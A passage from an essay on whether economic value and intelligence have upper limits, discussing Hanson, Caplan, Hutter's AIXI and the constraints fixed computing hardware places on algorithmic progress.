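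Total progress across a series of new tasks could still have a limit. The economist Robin Hanson argues that it must have one in *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Because nothing travels faster than light, it could not reach beyond the roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years. Each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

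The conclusion hardly depends on how much value one atom can support. Even if each atom could support an economy the size of today's world economy, growth at this rate would reach the limit in about 3,500 years. If each could support ten billion times more, reaching the limit would take only 500 years longer.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib that economics is about value, not matter, and that in virtual reality everyone could rule a simulated utopia with few atoms. Hanson answered by asking what it would mean for one person to be 10¹⁴⁰ times better off. Suppose someone lives at subsistence level, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their standard of living. They can choose either 20 times subsistence for certain or a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence.

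- The certain improvement is worth √20, or about 4.5.
- The gamble's prize is worth √10¹⁴⁰ = 10⁷⁰, so even its tiny chance of success is worth about 10.

The person should therefore take the gamble. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough for a human to make that choice, so no human standard of living could be that high.

Caplan replied in *Robin's Atoms* with a universe that contains only one person and a perfect virtual reality machine. Whatever this person thinks of happens, and Caplan asked why we shouldn't call their standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in return whether people would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of such a life. His reply is convincing for people with roughly our preferences, but he concedes that someone might design creatures with different ones.

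Even what humans will value is hard to predict, though. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. By studying how much people benefit from additional horses, its economists would learn little about the benefits of medicine or music. People today may be just as badly placed to judge future goods. But to escape Hanson's limit, those goods would have to be better by a far larger factor than any past improvement.

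In a related argument from physics, *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that the speed of light limits economic growth, and that the physics of information sets a much higher but still finite limit on value in a broader sense. Both limits assume that current physics isn't fundamentally wrong. *The upper limit of value*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that physics allows infinities above 0.1%, which would make the expected value of the future infinite. That may matter for ethical calculations, but a finite limit remains far more likely.

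None of these limits is close enough to help predict AI progress over the next few decades. They rule out growth at familiar rates forever, but most AI forecasts don't depend on growth lasting that long.

### Is there a greatest possible intelligence?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers a limit on ability instead of value. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version scores every agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best decision in every situation but needs infinite computation.

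Hutter uses games to explain what maximum intelligence would mean. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy would be as intelligent as possible, and a faster computer wouldn't help. In a world of chess, programs could keep approaching the perfect strategy without ever reaching it. The real world is much richer, and he allows that intelligence there may have no upper limit.

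We also learn little from a maximum score about how much the last improvements matter. A score of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, but Hutter points out that converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) turns the finite scale into an infinite one. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more natural for chess, where a slightly better program is only slightly more intelligent.

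For long tasks, the converted scale can be more informative. Suppose one program makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps and another on one step in a million. Their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point, but on a job with 1,000 steps, the first program succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts and the second 99.9% of the time. Hutter and Gwern Branwen also note that a tiny advantage could decide a competition.

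No one knows where people fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum and sees no good argument that they should be, but he can't rule it out. So the existence of AIXI doesn't settle how much better than people a machine could be.

### New tasks on the same machine

The number of useful ideas, the value they create and the resources needed to use them can change very differently over time. Stockfish's developers still find ideas that win games, but their engine already beats every human even on low-end hardware, so for most players the more valuable gain may be analysis that needs less computing power. Similarly, for a whole economy, Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle advance orders of magnitude faster with little change in real GDP growth.

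When hardware is fixed, the gains from new tasks depend on how much computing those tasks need. Suppose each task needs at least 1% of a computer's daily capacity, whatever the algorithm. The computer can then do at most 100 such tasks a day. Better algorithms can free capacity until every task is at its minimum. After that, adding a new task means dropping an old one, and total value rises only if the new task is worth more. A growing economy can avoid this choice by building another computer.

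Young's model avoids the same constraint with a fixed workforce because each later product provides more benefit per unit of labour. A fixed computer would similarly need an endless series of tasks that provide ever more value per operation. Such a series could continue for a long time. A calculation that leads to a new medicine may be worth more than millions of routine answers that together use the same amount of computing. But if the most valuable remaining tasks are also harder, the minimum computing they require may be too high for value per operation to keep rising.

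Some tasks need more computation than is available. A machine that makes 10¹⁵ comparisons a day can sort a list of ten trillion different items in a day. Sorting 100 trillion takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons in the worst case, so no comparison-based method is guaranteed to finish in a day. The machine might use another kind of method or settle for an approximate order, but if the task rules those out, no new algorithm can remove the limit.

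For any fixed way of scoring a year's work, a fixed machine must also have a best program. One gigabyte of memory can hold at most 2 to the power of eight billion different programs, including their data, so at least one of them must have the highest score. New tasks can change the scoring, and a program that was worthless last year may become valuable. That can keep the total value of the work rising for a while, but it doesn't increase the number of operations the machine can perform.

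Hutter goes further and writes that an intelligence explosion, by which he means a rapid rise far beyond human level, "seems implausible" on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. But he doesn't calculate how far algorithms could improve. A fixed machine limits intelligence, but that limit could still leave room for algorithms to improve by 16 orders of magnitude, Forethought's highest estimate, or hardly at all.
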